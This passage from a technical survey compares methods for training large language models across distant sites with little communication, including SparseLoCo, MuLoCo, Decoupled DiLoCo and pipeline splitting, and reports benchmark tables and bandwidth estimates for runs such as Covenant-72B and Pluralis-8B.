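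Nous Research used DeMo to train Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, over the internet. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with INTELLECT-1, which had a quarter of the parameters and slightly fewer training tokens but did better on every benchmark given to both. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't prove that DeMo caused the lower scores, but it provides no evidence that DeMo works well at this scale.

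### SparseLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues developed SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's inner steps with top-*k*, error feedback and 2-bit numbers. They suspect that top-*k* fails in plain DiLoCo because the outer momentum keeps pushing the weights in the direction of the few large changes the sites sent. SparseLoCo replaces the outer momentum with the error-feedback buffer, which also accumulates past outer gradients.

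One experiment supports this explanation. DiLoCo without outer momentum reached a loss of 2.868, compared with 2.760 for normal DiLoCo. When each replica kept its own momentum and regularly deleted the largest entries from it, much as error feedback does, the loss was 2.761.

With eight replicas, *H* = 15 and 3% of the numbers sent, SparseLoCo reached 2.70, almost the same as data parallelism at 2.69 and better than DiLoCo at 2.76. Rarer exchanges and more replicas widened the gap to data parallelism, as these losses for *H* = 50 show:

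| | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, 6.25% of numbers sent | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, 1.56% of numbers sent | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

Moderate sparsification beats DiLoCo, but extreme sparsification does worse. The best share to send rises with the round length *H*, presumably because more weights change in a longer round.

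### The Covenant-72B run

Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could take part, and a scoring program chose which contributions to include. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with at most 20 in any round and 16.9 on average. Each round had 30 inner steps (*H* = 30), which took 20 minutes, followed by an exchange of about 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing. Participants sent 1.56% of the numbers. That share reduced quality in the small tests with *H* = 50, though the lower *H* should have helped.

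The reported line speeds, at most 110 megabits a second for sending and 500 for receiving, are too slow for the 70 seconds. Each participant's contribution was about 2 GB, so downloading contributions from 19 others would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. It would take 75 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, so participants probably needed several gigabits a second.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models trained on single clusters, LLaMA-2-70B and K2, and with earlier models trained over the internet. They ran all the tests themselves, so INTELLECT-1's scores differ a little from those Prime Intellect reported. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

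| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Single cluster | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
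| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 63.7% |

Across seven benchmarks, Covenant-72B beat K2 on three and LLaMA-2-70B on two, after training on fewer tokens than either. This is much stronger evidence that training over the internet can produce a large, competent model than INTELLECT-1 gave. The comparisons don't rule out a loss of quality from the method, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B may have had better data. Its last 14 billion tokens were a selected mix that included instructions, code and mathematics. Sarfi and colleagues say a matched run in a single cluster would have been too expensive.

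### Muon as the inner optimiser

MuLoCo replaces AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, for the steps each site takes between exchanges. Muon rescales the momentum for each weight matrix as a whole so that the step is about equally strong in every direction the matrix can act in. Muon's steps are therefore all nearly the same size, while AdamW's vary in size between replicas.

Thérien and colleagues studied MuLoCo, which is DiLoCo with Muon instead of AdamW as the optimiser within each replica. They found that replicas trained with Muon move in more similar directions, so less of their movement cancels when the sites average it. With more than two replicas, both methods perform worse than ordinary data parallelism with the same optimiser, but the gap grows more slowly for MuLoCo as replicas are added. MuLoCo also needs memory for three copies of the weights instead of four, and its steps take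 less than 1% longer. With a model of 3.1 billion parameters, it tolerated batches two to four times larger than DiLoCo did, which is useful because every extra site normally enlarges the joint batch. Sending updates as four-bit numbers and synchronising the model in fragments worked as well with Muon as with AdamW.

Another method, IsoLoCo, keeps AdamW and instead evens out the averaged outer gradient across directions. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* reports that Horoi and colleagues (2026) showed it handles many replicas better than DiLoCo does. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports that moving Muon's rescaling to the outer step gives a loss 3.4% higher than IsoLoCo's.

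### Partial averaging

Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, removed the waiting time in a different way, by no longer requiring the replicas to be identical at the start of a round. In the version without any waiting, a round goes as follows:

1. Each site applies the outer step with only its own outer gradient and immediately starts training from the result.
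2. While it trains, the sites average these results in the background, with all *H* inner steps available for the transfer.
3. At the end of the round, each site applies its new outer gradient to that average.

Unlike in Streaming DiLoCo, no update arrives late, but the sites start each round from slightly different weights. To bring the weights closer together, each site can also average its newest outer gradient with that of a randomly chosen partner before step 3. The GPUs have to wait for this gossip averaging to finish.

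In a simplified analysis with SGD, the limit on the average squared distance between replicas is proportional to

*F* = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

where ρ₁ is the share of the squared disagreement that remains after the background averaging and ρ₂ the share that remains after the averaging with partners. Exact averaging has ρ = 0 and no averaging has ρ = 1. The version without waiting therefore has *F* = 2, twice the value for DiLoCo, however many sites take part. Adding random partners brings it to between 1.5 and 2. With only two sites, averaging with a partner is already exact, so the version without waiting is the only one that offers them anything new.

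The method does not reduce total traffic. Koneputugodage and colleagues left out compression to study the averaging by itself. Other variants let each site exchange updates with a central synchroniser at its own pace, which helps mainly when sites differ in speed.

### The largest tests

| Method | Largest test with a direct comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion parameters, 2 replicas, *H* = 100 | loss 2.26, data parallelism 2.25 |
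| DeMo | 1.2 billion parameters, 64 GPUs, exchange at every step | benchmark scores equal to or above data parallelism |
| SparseLoCo | 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas, *H* = 50 | loss 2.36, DiLoCo 2.37, data parallelism 2.34 |
| MuLoCo | 15 billion parameters, 16 replicas, *H* = 30 | benchmark scores equal to data parallelism with AdamW |
| Factored Gossip DiLoCo | about 1.5 billion parameters | progress from comparable to nearly equal to DiLoCo |

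The measured penalties are small, but only MuLoCo has a direct comparison above 4 billion parameters, and Thérien and colleagues extrapolated the settings for it from smaller models instead of tuning them. The savings also do not simply multiply when a project combines methods. Epoch AI expects much larger runs over the internet to be feasible, but warns that many of the techniques are untested at scale or together.

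### The two-site example with smaller exchanges

At 4 bits per weight, the outer gradient of the 14-billion-parameter model shrinks from 28 GB to 7 GB. If the model has 40 layers, the sites can also divide the gradient into ten fragments of four layers each and send one 0.7 GB fragment every ten inner steps. This leaves at least one inner step, or 9.4 seconds of computation, to hide each transfer.

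| Two sites, *H* = 100 | Waiting at 10 gigabits a second | Waiting at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, whole model at once | 22.4 s per round (2.3%) | 224 s per round (19%) |
| 4 bits, whole model at once | 5.6 s per round (0.6%) | 56 s per round (5.6%) |
| 4 bits, ten fragments, overlap of one step | none (0.56 s per transfer) | none (5.6 s per transfer) |

Over the planned 11 trillion tokens, each site would send about 30 terabytes, compared with 118 for plain DiLoCo and nearly 12,000 for data parallelism. On the faster line, the time saved is only about one day out of 47, so two sites with such a connection could reasonably start with plain DiLoCo. On the slower line, hiding the exchanges would save about 11 days. SparseLoCo could shrink each exchange further, to about 0.4 GB, but this would not speed up training at these two sites.

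## What happens when sites differ in speed or drop out?

In the two-site example so far, both sites run at the same speed and never stop. The outer step in both DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo needs a contribution from every site, so a slow site delays all the others and a broken one stops them.

### Waiting for the slowest site

Suppose site A still needs 9.4 seconds per inner step, but site B has older GPUs and needs 12. With *H* = 100, site A finishes its round after 940 seconds and then waits 260 seconds for site B. This wait is more than ten times as long as the 22-second exchange on a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Together the sites process 2.2 million tokens a second, but they could process 2.5 million if site A didn't have to wait.

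Giving the slower site fewer tokens per step fixes a steady difference like this. If site B processes 10.2 million tokens per step instead of 13 million, its steps also take 9.4 seconds and neither site waits. A fixed adjustment doesn't help when the difference changes from hour to hour, or when a site fails. If site B goes down for six hours, site A's 400 GPUs lose up to 2,400 GPU-hours, about 1% of the entire grant for Ciccone's project. Such gaps are normal because public machines also stop for maintenance and make jobs queue.

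*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo from Google in which no site ever waits for another. Its reasoning comes from the theory of distributed databases, where a system that has to survive broken connections must sacrifice either consistency or availability. Ordinary data parallelism sacrifices availability, because every chip must always have the same weights and training stops when that is impossible. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the replicas differ for a while so that training can continue.

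### Independent replicas and a central synchroniser

Each site trains its own replica (a "learner" in the paper) on its own share of the data. It divides the model into fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, and repeats three things:

1. It takes an inner step. For each fragment, it counts the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since it last received a shared version of that fragment.
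2. It sends these counts to a central program, the synchroniser, in the background.
3. If a new shared version of a fragment has arrived, it overwrites its own version, resets the counts for that fragment and carries on.

The synchroniser holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. When a fragment's turn comes, it does the following:

1. It waits until at least *K* sites have reported. This number is the minimum quorum.
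2. It waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, in case more sites report.
3. It fetches the fragment's current weights from every site that has reported.
4. It subtracts them from the last shared weights, combines the differences into one outer gradient and takes the outer step.
5. It sends the new version of the fragment to all sites.

The method is synchronous when *K* equals the number of sites, while at *K* = 1 a single working site is enough to continue updating the shared model.

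The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. As in Streaming DiLoCo, a fragment may travel for τ inner steps while the sites keep training, and most exchanges take less time than that. The spare time is

slack = τ × time per inner step − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

and the synchroniser may spend a fixed share of it, below 100%, on waiting. With τ = 2 and steps of 9.4 seconds, the limit is 18.8 seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds and the exchange takes 5, the slack is 10.8 seconds. At a share of 80%, the synchroniser could give site B another 8.6 seconds to report, and site A would lose nothing.

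Older asynchronous methods suffer from staleness. A slow worker computes a gradient from one version of the weights, but the shared model has changed by the time the gradient arrives, so it no longer suits the current weights. Decoupled DiLoCo limits staleness because a slow site doesn't have to finish a fixed number of steps before it contributes. When a fragment is due to be synchronised, the synchroniser takes whatever progress the site has made, and the site then receives the new shared version. A site that has missed several updates applies them before it continues.

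When a site overwrites a fragment with the new shared version, it loses the changes it made while that version was in transit. Streaming DiLoCo reduced this loss by moving each site's weights only part of the way to the shared weights. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that complete overwriting worked better with larger numbers of replicas, probably because each replica's own progress is then a weaker guide to how the shared weights should change.

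### How much each site counts

A site that has processed little text since the last exchange should have less influence on the shared model than one that has processed a lot. The synchroniser gives each site the weight

*w* = tokens × (tokens / steps)

where both counts start from the last shared version of the fragment. The first factor measures the quantity of the site's work. The second is the number of tokens per step, which serves as a measure of quality, because a gradient from more text contains less noise.

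If site B runs at half the speed of site A, it can either keep the same batch size and take half as many steps, or halve its batch size and take as many steps as site A.

| | Steps | Tokens per step | Tokens | Weight *w* (tokens in billions × tokens per step in millions) | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 100 | 13 million | 1.3 billion | 16.9 | |
| Site B, fewer steps | 50 | 13 million | 0.65 billion | 8.45 | 33% |
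| Site B, smaller batch | 100 | 6.5 million | 0.65 billion | 4.23 | 20% |

Site B contributes a third of the tokens in both cases, but with the smaller batch it gets only a fifth of the influence. Under this formula, giving a consistently slower site a smaller batch therefore makes it count for less. This hardly matters if all sites draw on the same mixture of text, but if each country trained on text in its own language, the model would lean towards the language of the fastest machine.

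The synchroniser also had to combine the differences in a new way. Douillard, Rush and colleagues observed that the outer gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles. Averaging two such gradients of length 1, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. With eight replicas the length falls to about 0.35, and with sixteen to 0.25. Under plain averaging, the size of the outer step would therefore depend on how many sites reported in time. Their solution, radial-directional averaging, averages the directions and lengths separately and multiplies the results, so the combined gradient is about as long as a typical single one.

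In a test with sixteen replicas, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on seven text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on seven benchmarks with images. With eight replicas, the gain on text was only 0.3 points. The model's input embeddings, whose outer gradients are not at right angles, did better with ordinary averaging.

### How a failed site comes back

After a short interruption, a site simply resumes from its old weights and catches up as new versions of the fragments arrive. A site that has been away for longer, or that joins for the first time, needs a fresh copy of the model:

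1. It connects to the synchroniser and waits for the next fragment, which carries a time stamp.
2. It asks a healthy site for a copy of its weights and its AdamW running averages.
3. The healthy site sends them once it has seen the same time stamp itself, and keeps training meanwhile.
4. The returning site stores all fragments that arrive during the transfer, applies them at the end and starts training.

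The time stamp ensures that a returning site misses no update between the copy and the stored fragments. Recovery may take at most *H* steps, so the site is never more out of date than any other site could be.

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the copy contains three 4-byte numbers per weight, or 168 GB in total. Sending it at 10 gigabits a second takes about 2.2 minutes, well under the nearly 16 minutes that 100 inner steps take. With data parallelism, all sites would be idle for those 2.2 minutes, because a new replica has to start from exactly the current weights. At 1 gigabit a second, the transfer would take 22 minutes, and the healthy site would have to stop for the last six or seven.

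The synchroniser must not fail. It does only simple arithmetic, so Google runs it on ordinary processors, which break down less often than AI chips. Google also divides it into as many parts as there are replicas. When a replica disappears, its part of the synchroniser keeps running and gives the missing replica a weight of zero. This works if only the AI chips fail. When a whole supercomputer shuts down, its ordinary processors stop too, so a joint run between public machines would presumably need to keep the synchroniser somewhere else. Regular saved copies of the whole system's state are the last resort.

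### Simulated failures on millions of chips

Google developed the method mainly because of the failure rate of very large clusters. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and one of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. An ordinary training run stops at each failure. Google's "elastic" data parallelism drops the affected group of chips and continues with the rest, but all the chips are still idle for tens of seconds while the system rearranges them.

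Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the effect on goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps:

| Goodput in the simulation | 150,000 chips | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
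| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

With eight replicas, a failure interrupts an eighth of the chips and the others keep going. Each replica behaves like an elastic cluster an eighth of the size, which is why eight replicas on 1.2 million chips reach the same 88% as one elastic cluster of 150,000. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88% with 27% for data parallelism that isn't elastic. The 58% for elastic data parallelism is a better comparison, because Google already has the elastic version.

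The assumed failure rate of one per chip per year is arbitrary and deliberately harsh, but it would matter little at the scale of public supercomputers. One of the 800 GPUs in the two-site example would fail about every 11 hours, and pausing for a minute each time would take up about 0.15% of the run. Research groups have more to gain from the method's tolerance of slow or absent sites than from its tolerance of broken chips.

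### Quality under failures

Failures can also harm the model, because they make batches smaller and, in Decoupled DiLoCo, replicas return with old weights. To measure this, the researchers trained models on roughly a thousand chips while a simulator set when each replica lost chips, paused or returned, as if the run were far larger. The reported goodput is therefore simulated too, although the model scores come from actual training.

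The largest of these tests by training data used 1 trillion tokens to train a model with 5 billion parameters. Eight replicas synchronised 24 fragments in turn, one per step, so *H* was 24; *K* was 1.

| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Elastic data parallelism, no failures | Elastic data parallelism, 1.2 million chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, no failures | Decoupled DiLoCo, 1.2 million chips |
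|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput (simulated) | 100% | 58% | 100% | 88% |
| Text, average score | 70.1 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Images, average score | 58.7 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 58.6 |

All the scores are within a point of each other. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so lower goodput means longer training. On the simulated 1.2 million chips, data parallelism would take about one and a half times as long.

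The same held for a mixture-of-experts model trained on 170 billion tokens. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 2.8 billion. Its average text score was 68.4 with data parallelism, 67.9 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 68.4 with Decoupled DiLoCo under failures. Without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo also performed about as well as data parallelism for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on 26 to 141 billion tokens.

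Results were less even after fine-tuning. After identical fine-tuning of the 5-billion-parameter models, the one trained with data parallelism scored 21.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the two trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 18.6 without failures and 18.3 with them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Decoupled DiLoCo models scored higher, with 35.4 without failures and 28.7 with them, against 23.8 for data parallelism. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the results comparable overall. Differences this large in both directions suggest that much of the variation is chance, although both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored lower on MMLU-Pro.

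The results also depended on the length of training. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind data parallelism after 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1 on text) and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). In OpenDiLoCo, eight workers also caught up with data parallelism only towards the end of training. Under heavy failures, going from eight to sixteen replicas lowered Decoupled DiLoCo's scores slightly, from 54.6 to 53.4 on text at 2.4 million simulated chips.

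With the outer gradient compressed to 4 bits per number, the loss was 0.09% higher than with 16 bits, even under heavy failures. It was 32% higher with 2 bits and 83% higher with 1 bit. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, but it uses error feedback, which this test lacked.

### Mixing different chips

To test unequal speeds, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens using eight replicas, four on each of two types of its TPU AI chips. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added an artificial 10% variation in speed.

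| | Wait for all eight (*K* = 8) | *K* = 1, no grace window | *K* = 1, grace window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, average score | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Images, average score | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every replica to report wasted 16% of the machine time. When the synchroniser didn't wait, it usually took its outer step as soon as one replica had reported, which lost the benefit of averaging and made the model worse. The grace window, which could last up to one inner step, prevented nearly all of this damage without making any replica wait.

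The small lead over *K* = 8 on text is probably noise. In another test with the same model size and number of tokens, changing only how the weights were divided into fragments moved the text score between 54.4 and 55.4. The drop without the grace window, 3 points on text and 12 on images, is too large to be noise. With only two sites, the synchroniser either combines both replicas or uses only one, so a sensible grace window matters even more.

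Both types of chip in this test came from Google. Among Europe's public machines, LUMI has AMD GPUs and most of the others have Nvidia GPUs. Chips from different manufacturers can't readily exchange data at every step. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets them do so. One version passes the data through the servers' main processors, and a faster one sends it directly between the GPUs. DiLoCo avoids most of the problem because the sites exchange only weights, which are lists of numbers, over an ordinary network. Each site can train its replica with whatever software suits its chips.

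### Using machines that are free only part of the time

Because replicas can join and leave during training, a run can also use spare capacity, for instance at night. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent replicas, and added between one and twelve more for part of the run. Every run used the same total computation, so extra replicas could only make it finish sooner. For comparison, they simulated data parallelism with the same machines joining and leaving.

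| Extra capacity while available | Training time, data parallelism | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| +50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| +100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| +300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With data parallelism, adding a modest amount of extra compute slowed the run. The other replicas had to wait while each new one copied the model, and every step after that included an exchange over a poor connection. Decoupled DiLoCo benefited from each addition, and its text scores stayed between 60.6 and 61.3.

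The times for Decoupled DiLoCo are suspiciously good, however. The extra machines were available for half of the computation, so doubling the capacity could at best cut the time to 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75, which is the figure in the table. The other rows also match the ideal. The times look as if they were calculated by assuming that joining and leaving take no time, and a real run would probably gain somewhat less.

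### Runs over long distances

Google also tested the method over real long-distance connections. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight replicas in four US regions: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The connections provided 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which Douillard says existing lines between data centres can achieve. Steps took about as long as with all eight replicas in one data centre, because each exchange finished within the time of a single inner step.

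Douillard also reports that the system was "more than 20 times faster" than conventional synchronisation. The comparison is with ordinary data parallelism over the same slow connections, not with training in one data centre. At 16 bits per number, this model's gradient is 24 GB, and sending it once takes between 38 and 96 seconds at these speeds. Data parallelism does this at every step, so almost any method that communicates less would be much faster. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run with data parallelism would arrange for faster lines first. The more useful result is that distance barely slowed Decoupled DiLoCo. The published results for this run concern its speed, so the evidence on quality comes from the smaller models.

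A much greater distance would change little. Suppose two sites 14,500 km apart train a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters over a link of 25 gigabits a second. Light takes about 72 milliseconds to travel that far in glass fibre, which is negligible when the sites exchange weights every few minutes. At 16 bits per weight, each exchange would be 64 GB and take about 20 seconds, or 5 seconds at 4 bits. With 15-minute rounds, the 16-bit exchange would take up about 2% of the time.

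## Can a fast long-distance link replace DiLoCo, or can one model be split across sites?

With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies drift apart between exchanges. If the link between sites is fast enough, they can avoid this drift by running ordinary data parallelism and exchanging gradients at every step. Otherwise, they can avoid it by splitting one model between them, so that each site holds only some of the layers.

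### Ordinary training over long fibre

In the two-site example, a 36 Gb/s link could carry the whole 28 GB gradient during the backward pass, which takes about 6.3 of the 9.4 seconds.

This assumes that the gradient crosses the line only once in each direction. Suppose each site keeps ten copies of the model, as Ciccone's run did. A single ring through all 20 copies would send 53 GB over every hop, including the long ones. Hierarchical all-reduce sends less by adding up the gradients inside each site first:

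1. The ten copies at each site add up their gradients, and each copy ends up with a finished tenth of the site's total.
2. Each copy swaps its tenth, 2.8 GB, with the copy at the other site that holds the same tenth, and adds the two together.
3. The copies at each site pass the finished tenths around until all of them have the whole gradient.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as in a single cluster, so the model learns the same from each token.

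NVIDIA used this method to train Nemotron-4 340B across data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. It split the exchange into chunks and sent them during computation. With 1,536 GPUs at each site, training ran at over 96% of the speed of 3,072 GPUs in Chicago alone, and MFU fell from 51% to 49%. The 21-millisecond round trip between the sites evidently slowed training little.

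NVIDIA does not give the bandwidth of the line, but it must have been high. The gradient of this model is 680 GB at 2 bytes per weight. If the GPUs were H100s and each step covered 10 million tokens, a step would take about 14 seconds, and overlapping the gradient exchange with the backward pass so that it added no time would need nearly 600 gigabits a second.

Meta trains on far more GPUs, but over shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes production runs, starting with Llama 4, on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. The runs use data parallelism across buildings, and the links between buildings have a third to an eighth of the bandwidth of the network inside them. For 400 GPUs with 25 GB a second each, as in Barcelona, even an eighth of the total bandwidth would be 10 terabits a second.

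Meta's results for longer distances come from simulations and from a testbed with up to 500 km of fibre on spools. They show that delay matters more when a line loses data. The sender detects a lost packet only after a round trip, and the usual protocol then resends everything from that packet onwards. In the simulations, raising the delay from 0.05 to 1 millisecond lengthened a step by 7% on a line with no packet loss, but by 30% on a line that lost 0.02% of its packets. Li and colleagues measured over 20 times more packet loss between Meta's regions than inside its buildings.

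### Do research networks have such lines?

*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) gives a wide range of typical speeds for links between sites. Special equipment for sites up to 40 km apart provides 200 gigabits a second per port. Rented machines in different cloud regions get only 1.4 to 5 gigabits a second, with delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds.

The terabit connections that GÉANT has planned for Europe's public supercomputers would be fast enough for ordinary data parallelism in the two-site example. They could also serve sites with 4,000 GPUs each, which would need about 360 gigabits a second. However, a research network also carries other projects' data, so its rated speed is a poor guide to the speed one training run could sustain for weeks. A project would have to measure that speed between the actual machines.

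If two sites of 400 GPUs have a reliable link of at least 40 gigabits a second, ordinary data parallelism is probably the better choice for this model, since it avoids any loss of quality from infrequent exchanges. However, both sites must still run at the same time and pace, and a fault at one stops the other.

### Pipeline stages at different sites

Two sites could split a 40-layer model, with site A holding the first 20 layers and site B the rest. Only activations and their gradients would then cross the long-distance link, because each site averages the weight gradients for its own layers internally. Each site would also need only half as much memory for the model.

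For the 14-billion-parameter model, sending activations between the sites takes far more bandwidth than sending the gradient in data parallelism. At the two sites' combined speed, sending activations would require 229 gigabits per second in each direction.

Larger models suit this method better because their computation grows faster than their traffic. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for each token, a stage with ℓ layers of width *d* does arithmetic in proportion to ℓ × *d*² but sends only *d* numbers. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the computing time but only doubles the data sent, which halves the bandwidth needed. If the same 800 GPUs trained Llama 3 405B, they would process 29 times fewer tokens a second, each with 3.2 times as many activations, so the traffic would fall from 229 to about 25 gigabits a second.

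The batch size determines whether a pipeline or data parallelism sends less. Data parallelism sends one number per weight at every step, while a pipeline with a single cut sends *d* numbers per token in each direction. With *N* weights, the pipeline therefore sends less if a step has fewer than *N* / *d* tokens. Chen and colleagues list this ratio for several models:

| Model | Width *d* | Tokens per step below which a pipeline sends less |
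|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 6.4 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 24.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 95.6 million |

With the example's joint batch of 26 million tokens, a pipeline would send less data only for DeepSeek-V3, which has many weights relative to its width because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

Meta's tests fit this pattern. With a link at a sixteenth of full bandwidth, data parallelism was 28% faster than a pipeline for an ordinary model of 17 billion parameters, but the pipeline was 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. With smaller batches, the pipeline was also faster for the ordinary model. In Meta's pipelines, small groups of layers can alternate between the two sides, so activations cross the link many times, which favours data parallelism.

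### Better schedules for a slow line

A pipeline can also lose time waiting. The sites divide each batch into microbatches, and in the usual schedule every stage alternates between a forward pass for one microbatch and a backward pass for another. If site A has to wait for a gradient from site B, its next forward pass is delayed too, and this happens repeatedly within a step.

CrossPipe measures the link between the sites and finds a better order for the computations. While site A waits, it runs forward passes for more microbatches. It also postpones computing the gradients of its own weights, which no other stage needs, and does that work in the gaps. The calculations stay the same, but the extra forward passes take up memory because the GPUs must keep their activations until the backward pass.

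Chen and colleagues tested this on the supercomputer Alps, with artificial delays between two halves of a model built from layers like those of Llama 3 70B. The line speeds below are what the delays would correspond to with 16 copies of the model:

| Time per microbatch | No delay | 76 ms, about 840 gigabits a second | 76 ms, 105 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual schedule | 151 ms | 242 ms | 321 ms |
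| Best CrossPipe schedule, same memory | 119 ms | 148 ms | 196 ms |
| Best CrossPipe schedule, twice the batch and activation memory | 108 ms | 115 ms | 145 ms |

With enough memory, high latency adds almost no time, but low bandwidth still takes up about a third of the time per microbatch. In a separate simulation of Llama 3 405B split across two sites, pipeline parallelism was up to three times as fast as data parallelism at 32 gigabits per second. Even at 512 gigabits per second, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site.

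### Compressing the activations

The company Pluralis Research reduces a pipeline's traffic about a hundredfold. Ordinary compression fails because errors in the activations build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tried compressing activations a hundredfold by keeping only the largest entries or by using a low-rank approximation, and the model did not train properly with either method.

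Their own method changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each token has a list of *d* numbers, which starts as the embedding that represents the token, and every layer adds its output to this list. Under the method, layers can add only combinations of *k* fixed directions. If the only permitted direction were (1, 2, 3), for example, a layer could add (2, 4, 6) but not (2, 4, 5), and a site could send the multiplier 2 instead of three numbers. The receiving site looks up the fixed part of the embedding and adds it back. The gradients sent back are compressed in the same way.

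With *k* = 40 and *d* = 4,096, each site sends 40 numbers per token instead of 4,096. The receiver recovers the activations exactly, but the layers have less freedom than in an ordinary model. This restriction did no visible harm in a small test. After 12 billion tokens, a restricted model with 640 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.53, compared with 12.61 for an unrestricted one.

Ramasinghe and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 small GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. With compression, it trained as fast over connections of 60 to 350 megabits a second as it did in a single region with at least 16 gigabits a second. Without compression, training was 13 times slower. The GPUs were slow, which left plenty of time to send data. In the two-site example, the link would still have to carry 2.3 gigabits a second after hundredfold compression.

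### The Pluralis-8B run

In May and June 2026, Pluralis used the method to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over the internet. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. Volunteers could join the five middle stages if they had a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, a connection of 200 megabits a second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. About 60 volunteer machines took part at any time, and over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

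The copies of each stage were only loosely synchronised. Each copy took its own optimiser steps, and every 20 steps the copies averaged 5% of their weights in the background, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps. Both this loose synchronisation and the compression changed the training mathematics.

It processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Relative to its GPUs' rated speed, it was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, which is high for volunteers' machines on home and office connections. Network delay and the type of GPU limited the speed more than bandwidth did.

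The final loss was 2.41. A comparison run in a single cluster lasted 27,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the full run, and had a slightly lower loss throughout. Both runs used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the harm done by unreliable machines and connections. The effect of compression and partial averaging on the loss at this scale remains unknown.

No volunteer held the whole model, which could also matter for security, although Pluralis had its own machines in every stage. The memory saving is less useful for public supercomputers, which can each hold very large models. Splitting the model also makes the sites more dependent on each other. If site B stops, site A has only half the model and can't continue training alone, whereas with Decoupled DiLoCo it could.

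### DiLoCoX

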